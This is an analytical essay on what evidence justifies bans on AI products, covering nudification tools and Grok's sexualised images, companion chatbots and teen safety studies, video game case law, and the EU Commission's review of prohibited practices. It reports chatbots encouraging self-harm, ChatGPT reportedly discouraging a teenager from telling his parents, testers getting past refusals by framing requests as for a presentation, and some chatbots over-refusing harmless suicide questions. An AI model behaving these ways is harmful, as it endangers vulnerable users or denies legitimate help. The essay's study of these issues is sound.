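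Hotline figures can be even more misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects American reports of child abuse material, received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Most of the AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in material it had gathered to train its models. Those images were a serious matter, but they were not evidence that anyone had used AI to make new ones.

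Web traffic gives a better idea of demand. The research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 nudification services in September 2023. That total could include the same person several times if they visited three of the sites or used both a phone and a laptop. Some visitors will have left without making a picture, and others may have made hundreds. Counts of app downloads have a further problem when they include general photo editors that can undress people, because most users may want the editors for something else.

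These figures can't be added together because they can count the same incident more than once. One girl might report a picture in a survey and to a hotline and also appear in a police file, while the boy who made it is counted in the traffic figures.

### Three million pictures in eleven days

The largest estimates concern Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, often by putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could collect them on a scale impossible with a private app.

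*The New York Times* estimated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in eleven days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its share (65%) was higher than the newspaper's (41%) partly because it also counted images of men and children and used a broad definition of "sexualised" that covered swimwear.

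The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. That range does not account for mistakes about people's ages. The researchers did not examine users' requests, so they could not say how many images showed real people who had not consented. Some users may have asked for images of themselves or of people who did not exist. However, the count left out images that users made privately.

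Three million is therefore neither the number of victims nor the number of pictures the new European ban would cover. The ban applies only to images showing intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, so it doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture, however humiliating. Still, if only one picture in a hundred met that definition, a single product would have published 30,000 of them in eleven days. That is strong evidence that a general image generator with weak safeguards can cause large-scale harm, but it is less useful as evidence about purpose-built apps.

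### What the European ban forbids

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, which was meant to simplify the AI Act, did not contain this ban. The European Parliament and national governments added it during negotiations, after the Grok episode had become a scandal, so it had no impact assessment. The legislators wrote of "widespread use" without giving figures, although better evidence of scale was available.

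Since 2 December 2026, purpose-built nudification apps have been illegal outright, while the maker of a general image generator can comply by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. The same rules apply to systems that make child sexual abuse material.

The European Union lists possible safeguards, such as removing certain images from training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably stop the system from producing the images or make that sufficiently unlikely. The company must also respond when people find ways around them. Its duties depend on the system, including whether the company controls access through a website or has released the model for anyone to download.

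A magnet seller complied by changing the magnet once, but the maker of an image generator has to keep adjusting its product as users' behavior changes. The maker will also find it hard to know what is enough to comply until the Commission finishes its guidelines. The consultation on a draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

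Whether deployers, meaning organisations and professionals who use AI, break the law depends on their purpose. An advertising agency does not break it by making a shoe advert with a badly protected generator, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. The agency does break it by setting out to make a fake nude of a real person without consent, even with a well-protected system.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so only other laws could apply to a teenager who uses a nudification app at home on a classmate's photograph. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize creating and publicly sharing such pictures when this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply. The new ban therefore serves mainly to cut off the supply of software.

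An app designed to make nudes of real people can stay legal only if it has a reliable way to collect their explicit consent. Researchers may test whether a system produces child abuse material, where national law gives them a defence.

### British and American measures

Britain has new criminal offences of making or supplying nudification tools. The Home Office explained them to police on 15 October in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). A separate offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent came into force in February 2026. Someone who makes such an image can therefore be prosecuted in Britain even if they never share it, which the EU directive does not require.

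In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban nudification software. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen nudification websites under existing laws, including California's unfair competition law, and several of the sites went offline.

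California's Assembly Bill 621, which took effect in January 2026, targets businesses that keep nudification services running. Victims can sue companies that knowingly help these services, and public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. A company that continues to provide essential services to a site after receiving evidence of what the site does may be presumed to have known. This approach requires evidence about a particular site, so it is not a category ban.

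### Free expression, general tools and foreign sellers

Some people worry that a ban on software also restricts art and satire. A realistic picture of a naked president may be a political statement, and the EU ban has no general exception for satire. Defenders of the ban can reply that an artist may still draw the president naked as a cartoon. The ban also differs from the American law on computer-made images that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002, because the EU ban concerns images with an identifiable victim. These points answer most of the objection, though satirists who need realism for a joke still lose something.

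Developers of general tools have a stronger complaint, because no filter is perfect and a company facing a large fine may block breastfeeding advice, medical pictures and paintings to be safe. Legislators tried to prevent this by requiring only reasonable measures and saying that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make images. Whether that works will depend on how authorities treat a company whose safeguards fail occasionally. The magnet case, in which the court required the CPSC to consider what teachers and scientists would lose, suggests that authorities should also count the legitimate images that filters block. This matters much less for purpose-built nudification apps, which have very few legitimate uses.

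Labelling would be easier on developers but would do little for victims, because a girl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of her gains little from proof that it is fake. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that companies whose generators were on the EU market before August 2026 must now add a machine-readable mark to their output showing that it is AI-generated.

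Enforcement abroad is the hardest problem. The EU ban applies to foreign companies that supply Europeans, but an anonymous operator can close one website and open another. Magnet sellers came and went in a similar way. A CPSC contractor found 69 online sellers of magnet sets in late 2018. By 2020, only nine of them were still selling the sets, but 29 new sellers had appeared. Many of the sellers were in China or Hong Kong. Software is even harder to stop because it never passes through customs, and people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it.

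A ban can still make the apps harder to find and pay for. Most users are not experts, and they rely on app stores, search engines and card payments, which authorities can reach more easily than an anonymous developer. But a count of closed websites would not show that fewer people are being harmed, because users may move elsewhere. To show that, researchers would need to ask similar samples of young people the same questions every year, starting before the ban took effect.

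## Showing that video games or companion chatbots cause psychological harm

It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a patient's depression than that swallowed magnets made a hole in a child's bowel, because a patient who talks to a chatbot for hours every night may have been depressed first. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children because it found the evidence that the games cause harm too weak. Legislators are now restricting companion chatbots for children, although researchers have studied these chatbots for a much shorter time than video games.

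### Lonely users and missing comparisons

Lonely people look for company, so a product that offers company will attract them whether or not it makes them lonelier. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that using a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or a condition requiring professional help. Comparing the well-being of children who befriend chatbots with that of other children would probably show a difference even if the chatbots had no effect.

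Psychological effects can also develop slowly. Someone who stops seeing friends over the course of a year may have changed schools or gone through their parents' divorce in the same year. An experiment that lasts a month could miss the change.

Deaths are the most alarming evidence and the hardest to interpret. If ten million teenagers used chatbots and six in every 100,000 teenagers died by suicide each year, about 600 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about 60 more deaths, but nobody could tell which deaths chatbots had caused. It would also be impossible to identify any teenagers whose suicides chatbots had prevented.

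Researchers usually rank case reports lowest as evidence of cause. Surveys are better because they can show whether heavy users are unhappier than other people, but they can't show whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first. In a long-term study, researchers question the same people again later, so they can check whether the heavy use came first, though something else may still have caused both.

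A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning people to use the product or not by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start. But no ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage them to kill themselves. Trials are also too small to study deaths. At the rate above, researchers would expect 0.06 suicides a year in a trial of 1,000 teenagers, so they measure outcomes such as loneliness instead.

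### The video game case

In 2005 California banned selling or renting certain violent video games to anyone under 18. The law covered games that let players kill, maim or sexually assault a human figure, if they were also offensive by community standards and had no serious value for minors. A shop could be fined up to $1,000, but parents could still buy the games for their children. The industry sued, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* the Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two. The Entertainment Software Association (2024), one of the winning parties, summarises the ruling as saying that games have the same constitutional protection as books and films.

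California therefore had to show that there was an actual problem and that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could make their own prediction from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

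The state relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few of his colleagues. In a typical experiment, they had some people play a violent game and others a non-violent one, then tested how aggressive each group was, for example by measuring how loud a noise players chose to make or checking whether they completed "explo_e" as "explode" or "explore". In testimony published by Justia (2006), Anderson estimated that 5 to 15 minutes of play might be enough to produce a short-term effect. In other studies, researchers asked children which games they played and how often they got into fights.

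Scalia's opinion dismissed nearly all of this research as correlation, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) describes as part of a "failure of proof". That is a little unfair to the experiments, which could show cause because the researchers chose who played which game. But the experiments measured effects such as louder noises, which are much less serious than assault. The surveys measured something closer to real violence, but their results may reflect aggressive children preferring violent games. California therefore had good evidence only that the games caused trivial effects.

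The majority also found the effects too small to justify the ban. Anderson had testified that they were about as large as the effects of television violence, and that researchers had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. If such effects justified a ban on selling games, they seemed to justify a ban on cartoons too, which California did not intend to pass.

Two of the seven justices in the majority, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, agreed only with the result. They thought the law was too vague, but also that the court was too quick to assume that an interactive game affects a child the same way a book does.

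Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He called the law a "modest restriction" and accepted that very violent games can teach children to be aggressive, according to EBSCO. He attached long lists of studies on both sides and argued that judges, who are not experts, should defer to the legislature when experts disagree. He also saw an inconsistency with *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the court had let states ban the sale of sexual magazines to minors although no study had demonstrated that the magazines harmed them. Justice Clarence Thomas, the other dissenter, did not rely on studies because he thought the Constitution gave companies no right to speak to children without going through their parents.

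Calvert, Bunker and Bissell write that the majority set the bar "exceedingly high - perhaps too high", and they see an apparent inconsistency with Scalia's opinion two years earlier in a case about swearing on television. He wrote there that nobody could demand a controlled study that deliberately exposed some children to indecent broadcasts. Part of the difference is that the television case depended on whether an agency had explained itself properly, which is an easier test to pass than the one for restricting speech.

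Scientists had signed briefs on both sides of the games case. In *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?*, Sacks, Bushman and Anderson compared the two groups' expertise, though Anderson was not neutral because the argument was about his own research. In 2020 the American Psychological Association still found a small, reliable link between violent games and aggressive behaviour such as shouting and pushing, but not enough evidence that the games cause violence. If the association is right, the court majority's reading of the evidence has held up fairly well.

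### Age checks and chatbot speech

*Brown* made it hard to keep children away from legal speech, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court made it easier to restrict their access to pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires sexually explicit websites to verify that visitors are adults (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*).

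The court treated the age check as only an incidental burden on adults, so Texas had to show only that the law served an important interest and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* reports that Justice Elena Kagan objected to this lower standard in her dissent.

*Paxton* gives chatbot laws only limited support. The free speech group FIRE notes that the majority confined its reasoning to material that is legally obscene for minors. A state could probably rely on the decision to require age checks for sexual chatbots. But it is not obscene for a chatbot to tell a lonely 15-year-old that it missed her, so a ban on that conversation looks more like the law in *Brown*.

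Chatbot output may not count as protected speech, however. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user of the companion service Character.AI, declined to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage of the case. If higher courts decided that chatbot output is not protected speech, a chatbot ban might need no more evidence than ordinary economic legislation, for which "rational speculation" is enough. Otherwise, legislators would need better evidence than California had in 2011.

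### Studies of loneliness and attachment

Short experiments with companion chatbots have had fairly favorable results. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly critical of these chatbots, describes research by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Users seemed to benefit because they felt heard. But relief after a conversation does not show that users will be less lonely a year later.

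People have also reported much larger benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) discusses a survey in which 3% of students who used the companion app Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These accounts have the same weakness as reports of deaths, because nobody knows what the students would have done without the app. The same paper summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games were more habit-forming.

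OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

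People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for how they had felt at the start. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted, and someone having a bad month might feel lonelier and also chat more. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes such as holidays or the time of year.

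The randomly assigned conditions made little difference. Discussing personal topics was associated with more loneliness than choosing topics freely, but the coefficient was only 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, and people assigned personal topics were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assigned format and topic affected. Participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers who chat all night.

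*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what makes a chatbot a companion. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute added a pattern to a language model's internal calculations to make it relationship-seeking, or subtracted the pattern to make it colder. A relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about its own supposed experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, and the participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

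In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, but it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions and averaged 6 points higher. Psychologists associate dependence with wanting something more while enjoying it less. The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's emotional or social health after the four weeks.

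This is good evidence that companion-like behaviour causes attachment, at least in adults. Attachment isn't an injury in itself, since people also feel sad when a television series ends. But averages can miss rare, severe harm. If a chatbot caused such harm to one user in a thousand, a trial as large as OpenAI's would include about one such person, and the average would hardly change.

The best evidence on longer use is a study of people who had chosen to use a chatbot themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. It found that people who used the chatbot heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users, and that those who did had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

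The link was small. People whose use was one standard deviation (a typical difference between people) more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. One standard deviation more time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being through less time with others, which is too small to notice in a single person.

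The direction of causation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues accounted for initial well-being but measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and well-being, so some users may have turned to the chatbot because they had lost touch with friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

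Loneliness could be both a cause and an effect of using companion chatbots. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to companions because they were lonely, then grew more distant from their offline relationships as they continued. If this is common, a study that controls for loneliness at the start could underestimate the harm, because earlier chatbot use may have caused some of that loneliness.

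### Unsafe replies to imaginary teenagers

Testing what a chatbot writes is much easier than measuring its effect on people. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants, chosen from the most visited. One researcher posed as a teenager in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault, and drug or alcohol use. Two paediatricians then rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

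| Rating | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Highly empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 40% | 90% |
| Suggested a specific source of help | 11% | 73% |

These results come closer to the evidence a category ban needs than a single tragedy does, because they compare many companions with an obvious alternative. The companions were worse even at sounding sympathetic, which is supposed to be their strength. Nine of the 15 set a minimum age of 18, so their makers could say the test used them improperly. But only five had any standard procedure for checking age, and typing in a date of birth counted as a check.

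Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented ten therapy and companion bots with bad ideas from fictional teenagers. One girl wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and three of the ten bots supported the idea, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026). The review also describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old who was harming herself and received harmful content 44% of the time. The testers sometimes got past a refusal by saying the question was for a presentation.

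Zuromski and her colleagues at Crisis Text Line, an American crisis service, found that chatbots had become much better at responding to direct statements about suicide but still missed hints spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk. Chatbots also sometimes make the opposite mistake and refuse even harmless questions about suicide.

Newer tests are designed to be more realistic. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses a language model to play a teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot suggests telling a parent, for example, the test copies the conversation, and the simulated teenager agrees in one copy and declines in the other. Researchers can then see whether the chatbot drops the suggestion too easily.

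All these tests identify a hazard without measuring the risk to real teenagers. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or their likelihood of seeking help. They conclude that regulation is largely coming before the evidence, though they also think the deaths show a need to regulate.

### Lawsuits after deaths

Two deaths are often cited in these debates. One was that of a 14-year-old in Florida who had talked extensively about suicide with a Character.AI chatbot, which did not encourage him to speak to his family or a professional. The other was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, who died in 2025. According to the review by Zuromski and colleagues, ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him. Both boys' parents sued. OpenAI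 has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said he had had suicidal thoughts long before.

Unlike a death certificate, the conversations show how a chatbot could contribute to a death, but they don't show what either boy would have done without it. A jury can decide that a chatbot more likely than not caused one death, but a verdict would be little evidence about other companions, and ChatGPT isn't a companion app in the ordinary sense. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws. Those cases may produce better evidence than the individual lawsuits if the states obtain OpenAI's records of how young people use ChatGPT.

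### What lawmakers relied on

The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult, and could pay up to $250,000 for each violation.

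The US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains five findings and cites no study for any of them. The claim that companion chatbots can produce sexually explicit content for children is easy to support, because testers have seen it happen. The claim that they expose children to addiction and self-harm is causal and needs far more evidence. Another finding is that protecting children from companions is a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in free speech cases. A court that followed *Brown* would not accept Congress's assertion alone and would ask for the studies.

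As of June, the full Senate had not voted on the bill. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a later dispute between the House and Senate over other child-safety proposals that cover chatbots.

New York's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans a dozen chatbot features for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not claim to have human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with a child, flatter the child, give personal opinions, or encourage self-harm or secrecy. The law only lists features, but it is close to a category ban for children because a chatbot that can't claim emotions or a relationship is hardly a companion.

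The law has no section explaining the evidence for it. In the New York State Senate's announcement, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, the sponsor's office said the bill reflected "the most current research" and the attorney general spoke of "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose children to dangerous content, but neither named a study. The advocacy group Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) gave legislative staff more detail, including the group's own tests of chatbots and a list of seven lawsuits against OpenAI.

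Individual deaths seem to have been more persuasive. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, argued that legislators had to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, at the signing, Governor Hochul read from a letter by a mother whose 16-year-old son had died after long use of a chatbot.

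The evidence is much stronger for some of the twelve features than for others. In tests, chatbots have repeatedly helped imaginary teenagers to harm themselves, and few people would defend allowing this. The British trial supports the ban on claiming emotions or a relationship, if legislators want to prevent attachment. The law also forbids a chatbot to use what a child told it about their health more than twelve hours earlier. In the trial, people did not find the model more likeable or engaging when it could remember past conversations, so privacy is probably a better reason for that rule.

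In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would instead let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. The rules would also require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over when a user talks about suicide. The trials described above don't show whether two hours is the right limit, because no participant chatted for nearly that long on average.

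The temporary bans on AI toys in California and New York have the least psychological evidence behind them. Three-year-olds can't fill in a questionnaire about loneliness as adults can, so researchers would have to observe how children play and talk over several years, and the toys have not been on sale long enough for that. Legislators may still be right to worry more about younger children, who are less able to understand that a talking toy has no feelings.

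### Whether case reports are enough when children are at risk

Doctors have sometimes been right to act on case reports alone. In 1961 they noticed babies with severely shortened limbs whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide, and the manufacturer withdrew it from the German market within weeks. The defect was so rare that a cluster could hardly be a coincidence. Teenage suicide is much more common, so a few suicides among millions of chatbot users are weaker evidence that the product caused harm.

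Advocates of a ban can answer that they don't need to prove that a chatbot caused a death. A school would dismiss a counsellor who urged a suicidal boy to hide his feelings from his parents, without waiting for a study of how other pupils were doing. Death is irreversible, children can't be expected to judge the danger themselves, and millions of them would go on using the product during the years a good long-term study would take. This is a strong argument for forbidding chatbots from giving such advice, but a less convincing one for banning every chatbot that remembers a child's name and asks about an exam.

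A ban could also deprive children of something useful. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the bill, argues that young people use companions as tutors and coaches and to practise social skills. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by the research organisation RAND in which 19% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Without a chatbot, some would talk to a parent and others to nobody. These benefits are as poorly measured as the harms, so they aren't enough on their own to rule out a ban, but they do mean that a ban isn't automatically the safe choice.

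Broad definitions make the evidence problem worse. The digital rights group EFF warned that an earlier version of the GUARD Act could stop a pupil from using a homework helper that wrote "good question". The committee's version is narrower and exempts tools that can only discuss a limited subject. But it still covers a chatbot that simulates "emotional interaction" and responds to a user's emotional disclosures, which could describe a general assistant comforting a pupil who has failed a test. New York's law covers nearly any general chatbot, but prohibits only the features it lists. An analyst quoted by LaCasse said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

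Research on companion apps provides weaker support for a ban that defines the category more broadly. General assistants replied appropriately in 83% of the emergencies that Brewster and colleagues simulated, so evidence of bad replies from companion apps is a poor reason to keep teenagers away from assistants. But Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which a ban limited to companion apps would not have covered.

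Age checks affect adults too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone. EFF objects that users would have to hand over identity documents or financial data that criminals could steal, and that many people have no current identification. New York's law reduces this problem by requiring at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It also generally requires companies to delete the data immediately after the check.

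ITIF adds that children can easily get around many checks. The children most attached to a companion may be the most determined to do so, in which case a ban would mainly remove the product from those who needed protection least. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens with chatbots, so it is unclear how well the number of blocked accounts reflects the number of children protected.

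## Showing that a milder rule would not be enough

A legislature with good evidence of harm still has to choose between a ban and a milder rule, such as a warning, a design rule or an age limit. If a milder rule would prevent nearly as much harm, people could keep the product's benefits at little extra risk. The case for a ban therefore depends on how it compares with the best milder rule.

Suppose that chatbot toys would injure 100 children a year if the government did nothing. A rule requiring the toys to refuse dangerous questions would prevent 70 of those injuries. A ban would prevent 90, and the other 10 would come from toys that parents ordered from abroad. The ban would therefore prevent 20 more injuries than the rule, but it would also take harmless toys away from families. Many people would still choose the ban, but they should judge it by those 20 additional injuries rather than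 by all 90.

The EPA lost its asbestos case largely because it did not compare its ban with milder rules, as the "least burdensome" test required. Legislatures rarely face such a test, but they can do just as much unnecessary damage by banning something that a milder rule would have made safe.

### How milder rules fail

| Milder rule | When it fails | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The person at risk doesn't choose the product, as with surgical gloves | Who reads the warning and whether they act on it |
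| Design requirement | No design is safe enough, or users can undo the safeguards | Tests of the safest products on sale, including attempts to get around their safeguards |
| Age limit | Children get past the check, or the product also harms adults | The share of children who still use the product |
| Audit | Auditors have no independent facts to check the results against, as with emotion recognition | Whether auditors catch faults that investigators already know about |
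| Liability, which lets victims sue | Victims don't know what harmed them or can't find the maker | How many victims sue and how many receive compensation |

How much harm a milder rule prevents depends on how many companies comply. If half the toymakers in the example ignored the design rule, it would prevent about 35 injuries, and the ban's advantage would rise from 20 injuries to 55. Inspectors can estimate compliance by buying products and testing them. Most of the companion chatbots that Brewster and colleagues tested had no standard procedure for checking age, so the age limits that companies set for themselves probably do little. This finding is weaker evidence about a legal age limit backed by large fines.

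A government comparing a ban with a milder rule should be equally optimistic or pessimistic about enforcing each, because people evade bans too. An easy mistake is to estimate how far companies would really follow the milder rule but assume that everyone would obey the ban. The judges in the asbestos case told the EPA to assume reasonable enforcement of workplace safety rules, which may or may not have been realistic.

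A third question is what people would use instead of a banned product. A teenager who loses a companion chatbot might turn to a general assistant, which would probably respond better in an emergency. Another might find a foreign companion app with no safeguards and end up worse off than under a milder rule. Surveys before and after a ban could show which happens more often.

When a ban is meant to protect rights, legislators also have to ask whether safeguards would stop the practice from violating them. An audit can correct errors in a social score, but refusing someone a benefit because they returned library books late would still be unfair.

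### The Commission's two conditions

The European Commission had to decide whether existing rules were enough in its first review of the AI Act's prohibited practices, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Act requires such a review every year. According to Bertuzzi's *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026), the Commission missed its first deadline, in August 2025. It adopted the review on 20 May 2026.

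The Act gives criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list. The use must fall within one of eight areas, such as employment or border control, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. There are no such criteria for adding a prohibition to Article 5, so the Commission inferred them from the purpose of the Act. It decided that two conditions must both hold:

- A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and Article 5 does not already cover it.
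- A gap remains despite other EU law.

The Commission applied the second condition when a member state asked whether the EU should ban AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. Few people would defend such systems, but the Commission saw no need for a ban because EU laws on cyberattacks seemed to deal with the risk sufficiently. It will keep monitoring the issue.

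Showing that another law applies to a practice is usually easier than showing that the law stops it. The Commission accepted that other laws may not deal with all the risks of an unacceptable practice, because they approach it from different angles and are enforced by different means. Its second condition should therefore require evidence of how those laws actually work.

### The evidence in the review

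The Commission first asked the member states whether to change the list of prohibitions. Most of those at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that they had little experience of the existing bans, which had applied for only three months. From August 2025, companies could be fined for breaking Article 5, but the Commission wrote that the rules on enforcement would not apply until August 2026.

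A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents, or about 60, proposed new prohibitions. The Commission counted everyone who did not answer the question as satisfied with the list of prohibitions in Article 5. But the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, and a company commenting on the rules for recruitment software may have had no opinion about Article 5. The number of respondents counted as satisfied is therefore very weak evidence of support for the current list.

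The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025, taken from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright. About 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which have their own safety rules. The Commission also removed incidents that only transparency rules were likely to address and those it considered hypothetical.

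That left about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,100, for closer study. About two-thirds of these involved practices that Article 5 already covered or that seemed similar enough for the Commission to consider banning them. It gave only rough proportions because the database's short summaries often lacked the details needed to classify an incident.

### A gap for deepfakes and more monitoring for chatbots

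The Commission found one potential gap in the list of prohibitions, for systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. It decided that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not already cover these systems, because the software doesn't manipulate its victims into doing anything harmful.

The debate began before this finding. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had already told a member of the European Parliament in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. On 7 May, negotiators reached a political agreement to ban these deepfakes (digitalGOV, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*, 2026), 13 days before the Commission adopted its review.

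The Commission also did not properly apply its second condition to deepfakes. It discussed them without mentioning the 2024 directive on criminalising such images. There is a good argument that a gap remains, because the directive targets people who make and share the images, not the companies that supply the software. But the Commission did not make that argument or ask whether the directive would be enough once countries had applied it.

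Companion and therapy chatbots came up repeatedly in the consultation, and one member state asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that some are medical devices and must meet medical rules, while the most harmful may fall under the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation. Companies must also tell users they are talking to a machine, though knowing this may not stop a lonely person from becoming attached to it.

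The Commission conceded that most other therapy chatbots do not fit any use on the high-risk list. It decided to monitor them and collect more evidence before proposing changes. Data-protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms may still apply to them, but a company can avoid many of the AI Act's requirements by selling its chatbot for general wellbeing instead of treatment.

Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition beyond work and education, for example to migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a "lack of empirical evidence" that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. But nobody could yet show that those rules had failed, because they had not started to apply. Legislators have since postponed them until December 2027.

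### Weaknesses in the method

The Commission now expects more evidence for a new ban than legislators needed for some of the old ones. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the final Act contained more prohibitions than the Commission had proposed and assessed. One of the additions, the ban on emotion recognition at work, might well have failed the new test, because Hungary's data protection authority had already stopped emotion recognition at Budapest Bank without such a ban.

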